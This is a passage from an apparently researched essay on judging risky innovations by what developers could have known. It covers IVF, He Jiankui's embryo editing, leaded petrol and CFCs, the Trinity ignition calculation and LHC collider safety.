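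The argument for waiting is much stronger, although waiting for monkey studies would have meant a long delay. A team led by Barry Bavister, who had worked with Edwards, produced the first monkey conceived by IVF in 1983, five years after Louise Brown was born. Many of the women in Oldham would have been too old by then. But researchers could have examined the mice and rabbits they already had, tested their behaviour and followed them into old age. Those animals live only a few years, so the work need not have delayed anyone for long. The lack of such work is the weakest point in the case Edwards and Steptoe could make in 1978. Their agreement to stop at the first sign of danger does not make up for it, because it would have protected later children but not the first.

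### What IVF's success proves

More than 8 million people had been born through IVF by Louise Brown's fortieth birthday. Edwards won the Nobel Prize in 2010, after Steptoe had died. Brown married and had two children without IVF. Ramsey had told the Ethics Advisory Board that Brown could "in no way have a natural human life" because of her fame.

Studies of children born after IVF have been mostly reassuring, but they have found some added risks. In a 2012 paper, Michael Davies and colleagues compared about 6,000 births after assisted conception in South Australia with about 300,000 others. They found birth defects in 7.2% of births after standard IVF and 5.8% of unassisted births, but most of that gap disappeared when they allowed for differences such as the mother's age. After the same adjustments, the risk remained higher for a later variant in which a technician injects a single sperm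 into the egg, though the father's infertility may explain part of that. In 2013, Sven Sandin and colleagues reported on intellectual disability, the outcome Kass thought monkeys could never reveal. Among 2.5 million children born in Sweden, they found a slightly higher rate after IVF, about 46 cases per 100,000 child-years compared with 40. The largest harm probably came from the common practice of transferring several embryos at once to improve the odds of pregnancy, because the resulting twins and triplets were more likely to be born early and underweight.

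Kass had written that IVF probably carried a serious risk of damage to the child, but he was wrong. Edwards had argued in advance that early embryos resist malformation, so he deserves some credit for judging the biology better than his critics.

The success of IVF does not show that the critics were wrong to ask for more evidence first, because nobody in 1978 knew the Swedish or Australian figures. Louise Brown's birth also does not refute Ramsey, because his claim that nobody may ever impose such a risk did not depend on a prediction that she would be harmed. If that claim is mistaken, it was already mistaken in 1971 for the reasons that Fletcher and others gave, and it would still have been mistaken if she had been born with a serious defect.

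Some of his other predictions came true, including egg banks, paid surrogate mothers and parents choosing the sex of their embryos, although many countries forbid some of these. He also expected scientists to alter the genes of embryos before transfer.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. A third edited child was born to another couple the following year. He Jiankui had targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people resist those strains because both their copies of the gene are missing the same 32 DNA letters. He Jiankui recruited couples in which the father had HIV and the mother did not, and his stated aim was to give their children the same resistance.

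He Jiankui's team washed the fathers' sperm to separate it from HIV, so the editing was not needed to stop the fathers from infecting their children. The children then faced only the ordinary risk of catching HIV later in life, which they could avoid with the usual precautions. The couples did have a real problem, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, but IVF with washed sperm would have solved it without any editing.

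For parents who risk passing on a genetic disease, the usual alternative to editing is to test the embryos and transfer a healthy one. Edwards had wanted to make such testing possible from the beginning. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* records that it was one of the two core aims in his rejected application to the MRC.

The editing also failed to produce the natural 32-letter deletion in either twin. One had new mutations in both copies of the gene, whose effects nobody had studied. The other had a 15-letter deletion in one copy and an unedited second copy, so she probably had no resistance to HIV. He Jiankui's team knew this before transferring the embryos and went ahead, and he said the parents had agreed. The data also suggested that the edits might differ from cell to cell, in which case testing a few cells could not show which edits the rest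 of the body would carry.

The consent form described the work as an AIDS vaccine development project. It disclaimed responsibility for unintended edits elsewhere in the genome. Under its terms, a couple who withdrew late could have to repay the costs. Investigators in Guangdong province concluded that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests.

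More than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment within days, and many of them called it crazy. The organisers of the Hong Kong summit where he presented it called it irresponsible. In 2019, researchers from seven countries, including two of the pioneers of CRISPR, called for a moratorium on starting pregnancies with edited embryos. That December, a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

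Interest in editing human embryos has returned. In 2025 at least two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to develop embryo editing to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and its founder, Lucas Harrington, promised to test first in the laboratory whether the method could be made safe. In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

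Both sides have to deal with Kass's problem. Harrington's laboratory can count unintended edits, but it can't show how an edited child would grow up. Supporters of the moratorium have to explain what anyone will learn in ten years, and they have a partial answer. Doctors already use gene editing to treat patients who can consent, or whose parents can consent to a treatment that may help them. Treating these patients can teach researchers a good deal about the tool before anyone uses it on an embryo, though not how an edit affects development from the first cell onwards.

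### Would healthy children vindicate him?

He Jiankui has told interviewers since his release in 2022 that all three children are healthy. Even if he is right, three healthy children are weak evidence of safety, only slightly stronger than the two that changed the MRC's position, and some effects could take decades to appear. Even a large study of people who carry the natural deletion can mislead. In 2019 two researchers in California reported that such people die younger, then retracted the paper within months because of an error in the genetic data.

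Even if the gene-edited children live to ninety and never catch HIV, that would not show that the editing worked, because nearly all unedited children of uninfected mothers would also avoid HIV. By contrast, when a woman with blocked fallopian tubes has a baby through IVF, everyone can see that it worked, because she could not have had the baby otherwise. He Jiankui exposed the twins to a risk for a benefit that one of them probably did not receive and neither was likely to need, so the best possible outcome for them is that the editing made no difference.

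### Being glad that it was done

The twins may take another view when they are older. Without the experiment, their parents might never have had access to IVF, in which case the twins would not exist. Louise Brown could say the same of Edwards and Steptoe's work. It seems odd to tell Brown or the twins that the people who made their lives possible should not have done so.

The American philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of thinking in 2009. In one of her cases, parents can give their deaf baby a treatment that would let him hear. They reason that if they refuse, he will probably grow up happy and deaf, they will love him as he is, and they will be glad they refused. Harman accepts that their prediction may be true and that their later gladness may be entirely reasonable, but she thinks it gives them no good reason to refuse. Years later they will be attached to a particular person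 whose friendships and character have grown out of his deafness, and it is reasonable to prefer the actual life of someone you love to a different life that might have gone better. When they make the decision, they are not yet attached to that life. They only know that they would become attached to it, and they would become just as attached to the life of a son who could hear.

R. Jay Wallace reached a similar conclusion in 2013 by thinking about regret. If you wholeheartedly affirm that your child exists, you seem committed to affirming whatever was necessary for that, which may include a decision you know was bad. A girl who has a baby at fourteen may be unable to wish, all things considered, that she had waited. She can still see that she had strong reasons to wait and that those reasons remain. The many people who are alive because a war brought their grandparents together can be glad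 to be alive without thinking that the war was justified.

Salow points out that Harman considers only cases where people know all the relevant facts from the start, so her argument is not about luck. Even parents who foresee their later gladness perfectly cannot use it as a reason.

Gladness is an even less reliable justification for reproductive technology, because it hardly depends on how safe the technology is. If a version of IVF left one child in ten with a serious disability but a life worth living, nearly all of those children would still be glad to exist, and nearly all of their parents would be glad to have them. If gladness could justify ordinary IVF, it could justify this dangerous version just as well. A defence of Edwards and Steptoe therefore has to include the evidence they had about risk.

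### When the technology changes its judges

IVF gave more people a personal reason to approve of it, and its success probably also helped to spread views that make its launch look better. Kass had argued that infertility is not really a disease and that IVF treats only a desire, because the woman remains as infertile as before. The World Health Organization now classes infertility as a disease. Few funders today would put infertility aside in favour of population control, as the MRC did.

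Other technologies have also changed people's ideas. The introduction to *Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies* (van de Poel, Frank and colleagues, 2023) describes how the contraceptive pill helped separate sex from reproduction and made it easier for women to study longer and marry later. The mechanical ventilator changed the idea of death. It kept hearts beating in patients whose brains had stopped working, so a medical committee proposed the new concept of brain death. People who grew up with these ideas now use them to judge the technologies that produced them.

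Edwards and a co-author expected something like this. They described scientists working "as lay attitudes struggle to catch up with what scientists can do", words Ramsey quoted with alarm. The phrase implies that the new attitudes will be better, which needs a separate argument.

Before there were any IVF children, Edwards replied to Kass that insulin, false teeth and spectacles are accepted as medicine even though, like IVF, they do not cure the underlying condition. People could assess that argument in 1971 without knowing how IVF would turn out, and it is just as good now. The change of view about infertility therefore rests on more than familiarity with IVF.

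Embryo editing may one day need the same scrutiny. If most parents in some future country edit their embryos, they may see an unedited child as neglected and He Jiankui as a pioneer misunderstood in his own time. To show that they were right about him, they would need reasons that a sceptic could have weighed in 2018, and he offered none that justified editing those embryos.

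## Leaded petrol and CFCs: judging developers by what they could have known

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, helped to introduce two products that later harmed people all over the world. In 1921 he and his colleagues discovered that a lead compound made petrol burn more smoothly, and in 1928 he led the small team that developed CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) as refrigerants. Leaded petrol damaged children's brains for most of a century. CFCs thinned the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Condemning Midgley for both products because of these results ignores what he could have known at the time. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous, but nobody warned that CFCs might destroy ozone until 1974, thirty years after he died.

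### The warnings about lead

A petrol engine gets more work out of each gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air more before the spark. With the ordinary petrol of the early 1920s, higher compression made the mixture burn too violently, and the engine knocked. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, described his team's search for a remedy in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). Iodine and aniline worked, but nobody could get enough of either. Tetraethyl lead stopped the knock at about one part in 1,300, and Kettering expected engines designed for it to be at least 50% more efficient.

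Physicians had long seen lead poisoning in painters, printers and smelter workers, and knew that lead builds up in the body. Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, report that the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service in October 1922 of "a serious menace to the public health". He expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. A division head at the service opposed a study because it might take a year, and he thought ordinary use would show whether there was a risk.

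The Surgeon General put the question to du Pont, the chemical company that would make the additive, and Midgley replied that the matter had received serious consideration, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was nevertheless confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect. Another chemist, Kraus, had worked on tetraethyl lead for years and called it "a creeping and malicious poison", according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. Leaded petrol went on sale on 1 February 1923, while Midgley was recovering from lead poisoning.

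General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to investigate, but the terms increasingly limited the Bureau's independence. At first the company asked only that the Bureau give the press no progress reports. By late 1924 the contract required the Bureau to submit its papers to the Ethyl Corporation, the new company that sold the additive, for "comment, criticism, and approval". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, said the developers had also approached him in 1922 but dropped the matter after he offered to investigate on the condition that he could do so freely.

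In late October 1924, five of the 49 men working with tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died after violent hallucinations, and 35 others fell seriously ill. Rosner and Markowitz add that there had been more than 300 cases of lead poisoning in two years at du Pont's Deepwater plant. Workers there called it "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them snatched at imaginary insects.

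These deaths are weaker evidence of danger to the public than they seem, because the men had handled the concentrated liquid, which passes through the skin, rather than petrol containing a trace of it. But they show how little the developers understood their own product. Midgley later explained that his staff had watched for the symptoms of ordinary lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was badly poisoned.

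### The conference of 1925

New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol after the deaths, and in May 1925 the Ethyl Corporation suspended sales. By then, drivers had bought about 300 million gallons. Two weeks later the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held a one-day meeting in Washington with the companies and their critics.

Frank Howard, speaking for the Ethyl Corporation, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that would stretch the nation's oil. He said its record in actual use was perfect. Health officers in Ohio had questioned filling-station workers and found nobody the petrol had made ill, and a naval officer had leaned into the exhaust for much of a ten-hour flight without feeling any effect. An official from Pennsylvania pointed out that hundreds of trades already used lead. He expected street cleaners to flush the dust through the sewers into New York's rivers,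 where he thought it would make "a very suitable deposit".

Henderson had calculated how much lead people would inhale from traffic. He knew how much carbon monoxide they breathed on New York streets, and he could estimate how much lead an engine would emit with each litre of the gas. If all the lead left the engine, someone who spent ten hours on a busy street would inhale about half a milligram. Toxicologists thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause obvious poisoning.

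His figures imply about 100 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of air, far more than the few micrograms that later surveys found in most cities. But he was far too optimistic about how much lead a person can absorb without harm, because researchers later found damage at doses too small to make anyone look ill.

Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the leading American expert on industrial poisons, made an argument that did not depend on knowing the exact harmful dose. She said lead acts slowly, its early symptoms are easy to miss, and she knew of no lead trade that anyone had made entirely safe, even with a doctor on the premises. Nobody could supervise a whole country that closely. She also refused to believe that lead was the only remedy for engine knock. During the First World War, Britain had varnished its aircraft with a solvent that killed 12 workers, and its chemists had found a substitute even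 though the country was desperate for planes.

Kettering had already given the conference some support for her view. He said engines could run at high compression without knocking on alcohols or on benzol, a coal product, but not on the ordinary petrol that made up most of the supply. So the difficulty with the alternatives was quantity and cost. *Ethyl lead gas history* accuses industry executives of falsely claiming that there was no alternative.

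The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven experts, and they had about seven months. Government researchers examined 252 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol for up to two years. Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926), in *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, found "no good grounds" for prohibiting it, provided its sale was properly regulated. But they warned that they had studied few people for a short time, and that wider use might eventually cause lead poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They wanted the government to continue the investigation, but, as LibreTexts notes, it did not. The researchers had also found widespread stippling, small dots in the blood cells that can be a sign of lead, but they did not take it as a warning.

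### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist who advised the Ethyl Corporation, gave the conference a rule for such disputes that in effect let sales continue until critics proved harm. He said that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinions". If anyone showed that leaded petrol was an actual danger to the public, he said, the company would stop distributing it "from that moment".

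Part of this is reasonable, since anybody can imagine a danger. But the danger of lead was more than a mere possibility in Hansson's sense. It passes both his tests, since nobody thought breathing lead might improve people's health, and city streets would obviously have contained far less lead dust without leaded petrol. Hamilton and Henderson could name the poison, explain how it would reach people, and point to workers it had already harmed.

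Kehoe's rule, under which a company promises to stop when someone proves harm, works badly for a slow poison because people are already ill by the time there is proof. The rule also depends on who collects the evidence, and a company that has made this promise has little reason to look for it. The companies had the product, the exposed workers and the money, and for about forty years they paid for most of the research on leaded petrol.

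Another weakness in the evidence was already visible in 1925. Kehoe said that men who worked with tetraethyl lead excreted no more lead than people with no industrial exposure, and he inferred that the amounts did not matter. But the comparison is reassuring only if the second group is uncontaminated. Henderson noticed that even the control animals in Kehoe's laboratory had absorbed lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that the whole American population was contaminated too. He estimated that people who seemed normal carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as their distant ancestors.

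Reversing the rule completely would fail because, as Fletcher argued in the dispute over IVF, nobody can guarantee the absence of harm. It makes more sense to ask each side for the evidence it can produce. Critics of leaded petrol had shown a plausible route to serious harm. The companies could have answered with an independent trial, but they had turned one down before the first sale.

### A refrigerant that didn't poison people

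Most home refrigerators in the 1920s used sulphur dioxide, ammonia or methyl chloride, all of which are toxic. Methyl chloride has so little smell that a family might sleep through a leak. Doctors in Chicago reported 29 cases of methyl chloride poisoning from refrigerators in 1928 and 1929, and ten of the patients died.

Frigidaire, which belonged to General Motors, asked Midgley for something safer. Within days his team had chosen dichlorodifluoromethane, later sold as Freon-12, and made a little of it from antimony trifluoride. They exposed a guinea pig to the vapour and it was unharmed, but when they repeated the test with a second batch, the guinea pig died. Midgley later recalled that only one of their five bottles of antimony trifluoride had been pure. The others contained water, which caused phosgene, a poison gas, to form. They had happened to open the pure bottle first, and he wondered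 whether they would have carried on otherwise. This is a case of moral luck, though here the luck affected whether the product existed at all.

The Bureau of Mines then ran more serious tests, with a team that included R. R. Sayers, who had led its study of leaded petrol. The team kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs in air that was one-fifth Freon-12 for most of each day, for up to twelve weeks. Some of the animals trembled, but the team found no lasting injury. The gas also would not burn. Midgley demonstrated both properties at a meeting of chemists in 1930 by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

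Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, plastic foams and solvents, which released the gas straight into the air. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an extremely sensitive detector, found a CFC in the air over the remote Atlantic. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks these gases down. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the gases would end up.

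Their answer, published in *Nature* in June 1974, was that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom destroys an ozone molecule in the first reaction and comes out of the second unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle. One atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. Earlier work on aircraft exhaust had already alerted chemists to such cycles. In 1985 British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

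### How much harm each product did

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure to lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or between two and three points each. They combined surveys of lead in blood with records of petrol sales, so their figure may include the effects of some lead from paint and pipes. Tsai and Hatfield estimated in 2011 that removing lead from petrol prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year worldwide. Theirs is the estimate usually cited for deaths, but they extrapolated from American data and it could be much too high or too low. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

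Nobody has a comparable total for CFCs. In 1996 Slaper and colleagues projected that, even with strict controls, ozone loss would raise skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe by up to about 10%, with the peak around 2060. CFCs and similar gases also trap heat, and their warming effect is now about a fifth that of carbon dioxide. The much larger figures that people often quote are for harm that the Montreal Protocol prevented. In a simulation published in 2009, continued growth in CFC use would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065.

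On these estimates, lead has harmed people more than CFCs so far, although CFCs could have been far worse. But these totals do not show whether either launch was reasonable at the time.

### Judging a decision from its possible futures

Hansson designed a procedure called hypothetical retrospection for decisions like these. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) set out the steps in *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*. The decision-maker lists the options and considers the possible futures of each, looking especially for probable futures in which the choice would be hard to defend. The decision-maker has to trace each future far enough to include everything that matters morally.

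The decision-maker then imagines looking back from each future. She judges her choice by the values and information she had when she made it, and compares it with the options she rejected. She looks for an option that she could defend in all of its futures. If there isn't one, Hansson would have her choose the option whose worst moral failing, seen from any of its futures, is the least serious.

His example is a choice between taking an apple and tossing a coin, where heads wins you a holiday in Hawaii and tails wins you nothing. If you toss and win, you have nothing to explain. If you toss and lose, you can still defend the choice, because you had an even chance of something far better than an apple. If you take the apple, you will look back on having passed up that chance for very little. So you should toss the coin. Unlike an expected value calculation, this reasoning doesn't require you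 to decide how many apples a holiday is worth.

When Hansson asks whether you would regret a choice, he means whether you would find fault with the decision, not whether you would feel bad. He also holds your values fixed, which deals with the objection Williams raised against Rawls. A company therefore cannot defend a launch by predicting that its customers will come to love the product.

The table applies the procedure to Midgley's two products.

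| Option | Future that is hardest to defend | Defensible there? |
|---|---|---|
| Sell leaded petrol widely in 1923 | Lead slowly poisons people in cities | No. Experts had warned of this, and the companies had no data |
| Supply a few garages for a year and let independent doctors examine the workers | Lead proves harmless, and drivers have waited a year for better engines | Yes |
| Develop benzol or alcohol blends instead | The blends are scarce and expensive | Yes |
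| Keep the old refrigerants in 1930 | Leaks go on killing families | No. A tested substitute was available |
| Sell CFCs after the toxicity tests | They do serious harm in a way nobody had thought of | Largely |
| Hold CFCs back for further study | Leaks kill people while researchers look for an unspecified danger | Hardly |

The companies' best objection to a limited trial came up in 1925, when the Pennsylvania official asked where the doctors would get their evidence if nobody could buy the petrol. Henderson replied that the companies could supply a number of garages without selling it to the general public. A one-year trial would probably have missed the slow harm to children, because it would have examined grown men. But the companies could have defended that mistake much more easily than a decision not to run a trial.

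The decision to resume sales of leaded petrol in 1926 is a closer case, because by then there was a study and an official finding. Howell and colleagues had even described how their advice might come to look wrong, and had said what to do about it. The decision would have been defensible if the government and the companies had kept up independent checks on the public, but they let those checks lapse.

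The critics expected leaded petrol to cause slow, widespread lead poisoning that doctors would find hard to recognise, and it did. Nobody in 1923 could have predicted a loss of two or three IQ points, but harm can be foreseeable without being predictable in such detail.

### Did anyone look up?

The verdict on CFCs may seem too lenient. Midgley's team chose an exceptionally stable gas, and nobody seems to have asked what would happen to it once it leaked. If ignorance is a defence, developers can secure that defence by not asking about possible harms. Hypothetical retrospection is open to this abuse because it considers only the futures that somebody has listed.

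Much of the relevant science was already in print or soon would be. Physicists had known about the ozone layer since 1913, and in 1930 Sydney Chapman published his theory of how sunlight forms it. Chemists had shown in the laboratory that chlorine and light together break ozone down. A very well-read committee might have put these facts together.

A merely careful committee probably would not have checked whether CFCs could harm the ozone layer, and if it had, the numbers would have looked harmless. In the early 1930s manufacturers made less than a thousand tonnes of CFCs a year, mostly for sealed machines. If a thousand tonnes had leaked, all of it had reached the stratosphere, and each chlorine atom had destroyed one molecule of ozone, the loss would have been about 800 tonnes out of roughly three billion, and sunlight would soon have replaced it. To see the danger, the committee would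 have needed to know that each chlorine atom could repeat the reaction 100,000 times, and that production would reach about 800,000 tonnes a year by 1974. Lovelock had far better information than anyone in 1930, yet when he published his measurements in 1973, he wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard.

The 1930 launch is therefore defensible against this objection. Later decisions are harder to defend because, as Rosebury argued, the duty to investigate grows with the stakes. The persistence of CFCs was itself a reason for caution, since nobody can retrieve a gas that stays in the air for a century. In 1930 that was a reason to seal the machines well, but hardly a reason to keep using methyl chloride. It became a much stronger reason for caution once companies began putting CFCs into spray cans, which are designed to release the gas. Du Pont, the largest producer, did not invite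 its competitors to a seminar on the environmental fate of these gases until 1972.

After 1974 the producers could no longer claim ignorance. Du Pont told Congress that year that it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, which was nearly the promise Kehoe had made. The company then argued for years that the evidence was not good enough, before announcing in March 1988 that it would stop production.

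### What a developer owes after blameless harm

Even if the people who launched CFCs in 1930 did nothing wrong, they might still owe something to those the gas later harmed. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, calls this strict moral answerability. He developed the idea for accidents involving AI, but it applies to any technology. In his view, a person has to answer for a harm, whether or not they were at fault, if they caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

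Kiener's main example is Williams's lorry driver. Like all drivers, the man had an obligation to guard against hitting people. He fulfilled it but hit a child anyway. Kiener thinks that the parents may demand an answer from him, and that he must explain what happened, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge his part in it. If the facts are clear, he may need to say only that he did his best and failed. But he may not dismiss it as bad luck, because that would show disrespect and so harm the family again.

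This differs from strict liability in law, where a defendant may have to pay compensation however careful he was. Kiener's driver can escape blame by showing that he was careful, but he still has to give the explanation. Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the driver is answerable at all, because the accident reflects nothing about his judgment. Kiener replies that an obligation we have failed to fulfil becomes a reason to do the next best thing, as when a parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow. Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, but it explains why the shrug would be so offensive, which Shoemaker's view has more trouble explaining.

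CFCs are difficult for the account partly because many people contributed to the damage, including chemists, manufacturers, the companies that filled spray cans, and everyone who used one. Kiener holds that even a minor contributor is answerable, though the obligation may be weaker. The second condition probably excludes most customers, because someone who bought deodorant in 1965 had no particular duty to guard against damage to the atmosphere.

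The other difficulty is how broadly to describe the harm. Nobody in 1930 had an obligation to prevent damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew it could happen. But if the harm is described as injury to people from CFCs, the manufacturers clearly had an obligation to prevent it, which is why they tested the gas on animals. The broader description seems better. The lorry driver has a duty to avoid hitting people in general, not just one particular child, and a duty limited to the dangers a company had already identified would give companies a reason not to look for more.

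On that description, the companies that made CFCs owed the public an honest account of what they had tested, what they had not, and how much gas they had released. They could have given it in 1974 without admitting fault. Because the gas was still in millions of refrigerators, they also owed help in recovering it. The makers of leaded petrol owed an account too, but theirs would have had to include Midgley's letter of December 1922.

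## The first atomic test and the Large Hadron Collider: calculating that catastrophe will not happen

Three years before the physicists who built the first atomic bomb tested it, they were warned that the explosion might ignite the whole atmosphere. The first makers of CFCs had no such warning about the ozone layer. The physicists could not settle the question by experiment, because nobody would have survived if the atmosphere had ignited, so they had to rely on a calculation. Half a century later, when people asked whether new particle colliders could destroy the Earth, physicists again answered mainly with calculations. The answer was reassuring both times, but it is hard to know how far to trust such an answer, since careful and clever people sometimes leave something out.

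### Could the air burn?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could set off fusion in the atmosphere. An atomic explosion heats the surrounding air to millions of degrees, and if nuclei collide hard enough they fuse and release energy. Air is mostly nitrogen. If its nuclei fused and heated the next layer of air enough for fusion to start there too, the reaction might spread around the world. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, write that J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan that summer to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Oppenheimer and Compton concluded that they needed further experiments to rule it out.

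Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures and said decades afterwards that he hadn't believed in the danger "from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But at the time, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

The argument against ignition is that a fusion reaction can spread through the air only if it supplies energy faster than electrons radiate it away. When two nitrogen nuclei fuse, they can release up to 17.7 million electronvolts, which the fragments share with the nuclei and electrons around them. The hot electrons give off X-rays, and because air is transparent to X-rays, that energy escapes instead of heating the next layer.

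Lacking these measurements, Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, assumed the worst case, in which nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch and every reaction releases the full 17.7 million electronvolts. Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, and at about 100 billion degrees the losses were less than three times the gains. But a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse.

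This version of the argument comes from a Los Alamos report, LA-602, dated August 1946. The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945, so the report cannot show exactly what anyone had calculated beforehand. The physicists probably had the main argument in time, because Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, which remains unpublished, and the project's official technical history of 1947 gives the same comparison of energy gains and losses. That earlier version was probably weaker, since Teller told a colleague in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, when their conclusions rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Even in 1946, LA-602 called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

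In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to supply that basis. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government was interested in nitrogen. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed, so the worst-case assumption had erred on the safe side.

### Three in a million

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton in a Sunday newspaper supplement. She reported that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the world was greater than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

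Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. LA-602 contains no probability of ignition and no basis for deriving one. Kent, a Cambridge physicist, asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000. Bethe thought it was far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Bethe had earlier written that ignition was impossible and "not a matter of probabilities".

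Nautilus raises doubts about the interview because many of Compton's remarks in it repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, since Compton seems never to have corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity. It is safe to say only that the figure appeared in print in 1959 and that nobody has produced a calculation behind it.

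If Compton used that threshold, it was not cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so he could no longer defend that risk as necessary to get the bomb before Germany did.

The test's success is almost no evidence of whether the risk of catastrophe was three in a million or zero, because even at three in a million, a catastrophe would almost certainly not have happened.

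### The reaction that the designers left out

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands in a test called Castle Bravo. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, and treated lithium-7 as nearly inert. In the explosion, fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7 as well, which produced much more tritium. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls this a failure of the model, because the designers understood the nuclear theory but applied it too narrowly. They were some of the best physicists in the world, and they knew that mistakes could kill people.

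The ignition argument was probably less fragile than the Bravo prediction. The Bravo designers were trying to predict what the bomb would do, so any reaction they overlooked was likely to make their prediction wrong. Teller's group only had to show that one rate was larger than another, and they had already assumed that nitrogen reacts as readily as possible. An error as large as Bravo's would have eliminated most or all of their safety margin at 100 billion degrees, but not at the temperatures a bomb produces in air.

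Worst-case assumptions protect only against errors in the quantities that someone thought to include. LA-602 itself mentions a distant possibility that the air would burn in a more complicated way than the authors had analysed.

### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

Physicists who defended the colliders could point to a very large number of similar events in nature, evidence that the bomb makers lacked. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008. Critics feared that a collider might make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth, or trigger a collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state. The fear about RHIC concerned "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well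 as the two kinds of quark in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one might attract nuclei, convert them and keep growing until nothing else was left.

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some of them hit the Earth with far more energy than any collider can give a particle. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety report, estimates that about 10¹⁷ proton collisions would occur in each of the LHC's two main detectors over its lifetime. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed. The Earth has therefore already survived the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

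However, the Earth and the Moon could have survived billions of years of cosmic rays even if colliders were dangerous. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, the products fly onward at nearly the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their momentum largely cancels, so the products can be slow. A fast, electrically neutral black hole might pass harmlessly through the Earth, while a slow one could stay and grow. A fast strangelet might break up inside the Moon before it slowed down enough to do any harm.

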